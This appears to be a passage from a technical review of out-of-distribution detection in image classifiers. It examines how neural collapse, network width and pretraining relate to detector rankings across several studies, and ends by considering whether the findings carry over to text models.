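As a network gets wider, its test error often falls, rises to a peak near the size at which it can just fit its training data, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. In *Double Descent Meets Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ben Ammar, Brellmann and colleagues (2024) tested whether post-hoc detection follows the same curve. They trained four architectures at widths from 1 to 128, with five runs of each experiment, and swapped 20% of the training labels at random to make the peak visible. Scores based on logits showed double descent in all four, but some feature-based scores did not.

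According to the accompanying theorem, when a linear classifier is trained on Gaussian data, the average squared error in its confidence, summed over known and novel inputs, becomes infinite when the number of input variables is close to the number of training examples. This cannot be right as printed, because the classifier's outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most 2. The lower bound in the proof comes from an integral over a set of inputs with zero probability. The experiments do not depend on the theorem.

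Wider networks were better detectors in some designs but not in others. To explain this, Ben Ammar and colleagues compared the NC1 of a small network, from before the peak, with that of the widest one. The table shows their results with CIFAR-10 as the known data. An NC1 ratio above 1 means the wide network had collapsed more. The last three columns each give AUROC on CIFAR-100, first for the small network and then for the wide one.

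| Design | NC1, small ÷ wide | Accuracy, wide ÷ small | Maximum softmax | Energy | NECO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-block convolutional network | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.743 → 0.727 | 0.708 → 0.702 | 0.724 → 0.702 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.96 | 1.08 | 0.712 → 0.754 | 0.676 → 0.736 | 0.699 → 0.753 |
| Swin | 1.70 | 1.07 | 0.619 → 0.654 | 0.555 → 0.669 | 0.626 → 0.681 |
| ViT | 2.32 | 0.89 | 0.652 → 0.630 | 0.631 → 0.668 | 0.663 → 0.674 |

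Detection with the energy and NECO scores improved in the three designs where collapse strengthened and got worse in the one where it weakened. Detection changed in the same direction as accuracy in three of the four designs. The exception is ViT, where the wide network was 11% less accurate but had collapsed much more. Six of the seven scores detected novel inputs better with the wide ViT on all three novel datasets, while maximum softmax did worse.

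This is some evidence that collapse is a better guide to detection than accuracy, but it rests on a single design, and four matching directions would occur by chance one time in sixteen. The size of the effect also does not follow the size of the change in collapse, since NECO gained 0.054 on ResNet-18 but only 0.011 on ViT. The study reports accuracy without holding it constant, and its mislabelled training data are unusual. On such data, a fully collapsed network gives a cat labelled "ship" the same features as a real ship, so collapse partly reflects how well the network has memorized errors.

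### Twenty-two detectors on 376 networks

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) is the largest comparison that measures collapse. It covers 280 VGG-13 networks trained from scratch, 40 vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet then fine-tuned, and 56 ResNet-18 networks reserved for a later test. The known data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, and SuperCIFAR-100, which merges the CIFAR-100 classes into 20 groups. The VGG-13 networks were trained with three methods: ordinary cross-entropy, a method that also trains the network to estimate its confidence, and one that lets it abstain.

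Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier sorted the novel datasets into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the known data, as measured with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. House numbers were in the middle group when the known data was a CIFAR dataset and in the far group when it was TinyImageNet.

One of their two metrics, AUGRC, is the share of all inputs that a detector wrongly accepts, averaged over all possible thresholds. They tested novel inputs only against known images that the network had classified correctly. In that case AUGRC equals

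π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC) + π²/2

where π is the share of novel inputs in the test. For a given network and novel dataset, π is fixed, so AUGRC ranks detectors in the same order as AUROC.

The statistical procedure identifies groups of top detectors instead of a single best one. It ranks all 22 detectors in each setting and uses a Friedman test to check whether their average ranks differ. If they do, Conover's test compares every pair. A top group contains the detector with the best average rank and others that do not differ significantly from it or from one another. The pairwise tests do not correct for the large number of comparisons. A correction would keep every reported top group together but could add members, so inclusion in a top group is more reliable than exclusion from one.

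The table shows the detectors that appeared most consistently in the top groups.

| Novel inputs | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Near | energy, largest logit | no consistent winner |
| Middle | CTM, fDBD, energy | kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | residual length, ViM |

CTM is the largest cosine between a feature and any class's weight vector. NNGuide multiplies a confidence score by the feature's similarity to nearby training features. Kernel PCA reconstruction error measures how much of a nonlinearly transformed feature is lost when it is rebuilt from the main directions of the known data.

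On VGG-13, scores based on logits did well on near inputs, but scores based on directions and boundaries overtook them as the inputs became less familiar. NECO and NCI, which were designed for collapsed features, were also often in the top groups, though less often than CTM and energy. The transformers did not show this shift. Their best-performing scores on middle and far inputs mostly measured what lies outside the main directions of the known data.

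The difference may come from pretraining rather than architecture, since the transformers were pretrained on ImageNet before training on the known data and the VGG-13 networks were not. Adding pretrained convolutional networks and transformers trained from scratch to the comparison would separate the two explanations.

Rankings also changed with the size of the dataset. Müller and Hein's normalized Mahalanobis score beat the ordinary version in 93% of the VGG-13 comparisons but rarely reached a top group. In a further test on 47 ImageNet networks, it was the best detector in 34% of cases, more often than any other.

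### How far the networks had collapsed

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured eight aspects of collapse on the training data. Their measure of variability collapse is the usual NC1 divided once more by the number of classes. The table gives their measure, the usual NC1 (their measure multiplied by the number of classes), and self-duality, which is zero when weights and class means are perfectly aligned. Each cell shows VGG-13 first and the transformer second.

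| Known data | Classes | NC1 ÷ classes | Usual NC1 | Self-duality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.0081, 0.0120 | 0.08, 0.12 | 0.03, 1.27 |
| SuperCIFAR-100 | 20 | 0.0095, 0.0152 | 0.19, 0.30 | 0.05, 1.09 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.0079, 0.0124 | 0.79, 1.24 | 0.13, 0.85 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 0.0021, 0.0372 | 0.42, 7.44 | 0.03, 1.13 |

The transformers had collapsed less by both measures, but the difference was much larger in self-duality. The self-duality measure equals 2 − 2a, where a is the cosine between the matrix of classifier weights and the matrix of class means. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, a was 0.98 for VGG-13 and 0.37 for the transformers. Within-class spread on the same data was only about 1.5 times as large in the transformers. These transformers were therefore "less collapsed" mainly because their classifier weights were less aligned with their class means. This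 could explain why CTM, which compares features with the weights, did better on VGG-13.

The extra division makes comparisons between datasets fairer because it removes most of the usual NC1's dependence on the number of classes. The divided measure fits the paper's explanation that CTM succeeds on TinyImageNet because of strong variability collapse. It does not support the paper's claim that CTM does worse on CIFAR-100 partly because of a lack of variability collapse, since the CIFAR-100 networks had collapsed slightly more than the CIFAR-10 ones. The CIFAR-100 networks do stand out for weak self-duality, so that part of the paper's explanation is better supported.

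### Collapse and the ranking of detectors

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested the link between collapse and detector rankings more formally with a Mantel test. For each pair of network configurations, they computed how much the collapse measures and the detector rankings differed, then correlated the two sets of differences. The correlation was 0.63, 0.62 and 0.37 for the three VGG-13 training methods and 0.70 for the transformers. Shuffling the data almost never produced correlations this high.

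The networks differed in accuracy, but correlations of 0.32 to 0.59 remained after adjusting for performance on the known data. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that collapse and the rankings both merely reflect how well a network has learned. After also adjusting for the training dataset, the link remained significant in three of the four groups.

Adjusting for the dataset is important because there were only four datasets. In three of the four groups, the single measure most closely related to the rankings was how far the angles between weight vectors were from those of a simplex. For VGG-13, this measure averaged 0.25 with 10 classes, 0.14 with 20, and 0.07 with 100 or 200, so it partly just reflects which dataset was used.

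The correlation between collapse and detector rankings supports the claim that collapse affects which detector to use. However, it does not show whether collapse makes novel inputs easier or harder to detect, because a detector can rise in the ranking while getting worse.

In one experiment, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier changed the features directly, removing the directions in which the training features varied least before scoring. On the convolutional networks, this improved the Mahalanobis score in 50 of 64 comparisons, and CTM, fDBD and NNGuide in 70–80%. The removed directions include much of the residual subspace, which other detectors use to identify novel inputs, but for these four scores they evidently added more noise than information. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that irrelevant directions can obscure useful ones.

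### Choosing a detector from collapse measures

If collapse affects which detector works best, measures of collapse should help to choose a detector for a new network without any novel data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used the VGG-13 networks to train a simple model for each detector, which predicted from the eight measures whether that detector would be in a top group. They then applied these models to the ResNet-18 networks, which gave a shortlist of about eight of the 22 detectors for each network.

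They judged a shortlist by its regret, the difference in AUGRC between its best detector and the best of all 22. Lower is better.

| Novel inputs | Always CTM | Random shortlist of the same size | Shortlist from collapse measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2.08 | 1.46 | 0.93 |
| Middle | 3.56 | 1.38 | 0.88 |
| Far | 2.57 | 1.43 | 0.50 |

In the paper's main result, the shortlist reduced regret by 55–80% compared with CTM, the best fixed choice. But this compares the best of about eight detectors with a single one, and even a random shortlist beats CTM. Compared with random shortlists, the reduction is 36% for near and middle inputs and 65% for far ones, which shows that collapse measures carry some information from one convolutional design to another. A user would still have to pick one detector from the shortlist without knowing which is best.

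The method also standardizes the collapse measures within each architecture, so applying it to a new design requires a collection of networks of that design. It did not transfer well beyond convolutional networks trained on small images. Random shortlists did about as well on the fine-tuned transformers and the 47 ImageNet networks. The predictions for far inputs failed on classifiers built on self-supervised features, which are learned without class labels.

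Krumpl and colleagues compared only ResNet-50s on ImageNet, so the differences they found in detection support the view that the training recipe matters as well as the architecture. They related detection to accuracy rather than to collapse, so their results cannot show whether collapse explains those differences.

### Remedies for feature collapse

In an earlier comparison, *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023) tested remedies for feature collapse, in which novel and known inputs get nearly the same feature. They used two methods that, like DDU, estimate uncertainty in a single pass through a network. One was DUE, the Gaussian-process method of van Amersfoort and colleagues, and the other was NatPN, which estimates the density of the features. They averaged results over five runs.

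Adding a reconstruction loss, which trains a network to rebuild each image from its feature, did not prevent feature collapse or improve detection of novel inputs. The loss should make the feature keep details that classification does not need, but in toy examples some of this information still disappeared completely. Networks trained with this loss on plain handwritten digits became more accurate on coloured ones, but CIFAR-100 networks showed no similar benefit on altered images.

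One weakness of a reconstruction loss is that it applies only to training images. In the earlier two-bit example, the domain bit d is always 0 in training. A network can reconstruct every training input perfectly by always outputting 0 for that bit, without storing it in the feature. An input with d = 1 then gets the same feature as a known input.

The other remedy limits how much a network can stretch or shrink the distances between inputs, as in van Amersfoort and colleagues' work. This reduced feature collapse and could improve detection on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, but it brought no significant gain on CIFAR-100 or Camelyon, a set of microscope images of tissue. Most of the reduction in collapse came from the residual connections rather than the limit itself. This strengthens the suspicion that architecture accounted for part of van Amersfoort and colleagues' large gain on CIFAR-10.

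The constraint also made networks trained on plain handwritten digits less accurate on coloured ones, probably because it led them to preserve colour, which is irrelevant to identifying the digit. Keeping information that might reveal a novel input can therefore make a classifier less reliable on harmless variations of known inputs.

Pretraining made a larger difference on CIFAR-100. With a ResNet-50, pretraining on ImageNet instead of CIFAR-100 raised the average detection score (100 is perfect) from 81.7 to 90.2 for DUE and from 76.9 to 89.1 for NatPN. NatPN did better with no pretraining (85.8) than with pretraining on CIFAR-100 (76.9). Longer cross-entropy training may have removed information that NatPN's density estimate needs, but the comparison does not test this.

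Later work suggests that the kind of information a network is trained to preserve matters more than whether it is trained to preserve any. Teacher-Guided Training resembles a reconstruction loss, but its target is part of a DINOv2 feature instead of the image. It improved Mahalanobis detection on most datasets, including the tissue images. This is only weak evidence that features make a better target than pixels, because the two studies used different data and detectors.

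### Text models and other data

All the networks in these comparisons classify images, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier warn that their results may not carry over to other tasks. *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, discussed earlier, measured detection in fine-tuned text classifiers but did not measure collapse, so it cannot show how the two are related.

The geometry gives some reason to treat text classifiers with few classes separately from other text models. A classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative has two classes, so its simplex needs only one direction. Its features can collapse as an image classifier's do, leaving a large residual subspace.

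Suppose a language model predicts the next word by choosing among 50,000 words and word fragments, using a feature with 1,000 entries. A full simplex would need 49,999 directions, so the class means cannot all be equally far apart. They may also span the entire feature space, leaving no residual subspace. NECO's ratio would then be 1 for every input if it kept all the directions that the class means span. Complete variability collapse is also impossible whenever the same text can continue in more than one way, because the network gives identical texts the same feature even when the next words differ.

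Image networks with fewer feature dimensions than classes, such as ViT-B on ImageNet, offer a partial comparison with language models. MahaVar's variance term and Wu and colleagues' separation loss both helped less on ViT-B than on networks with more dimensions. Yet NECO had some of its best results on ViT-B/16, so a detector based on subspaces can still work when a full simplex is impossible, if the known data vary mainly in a limited number of directions. Only detection experiments on text can show whether the features of language models leave enough directions free for this to work.
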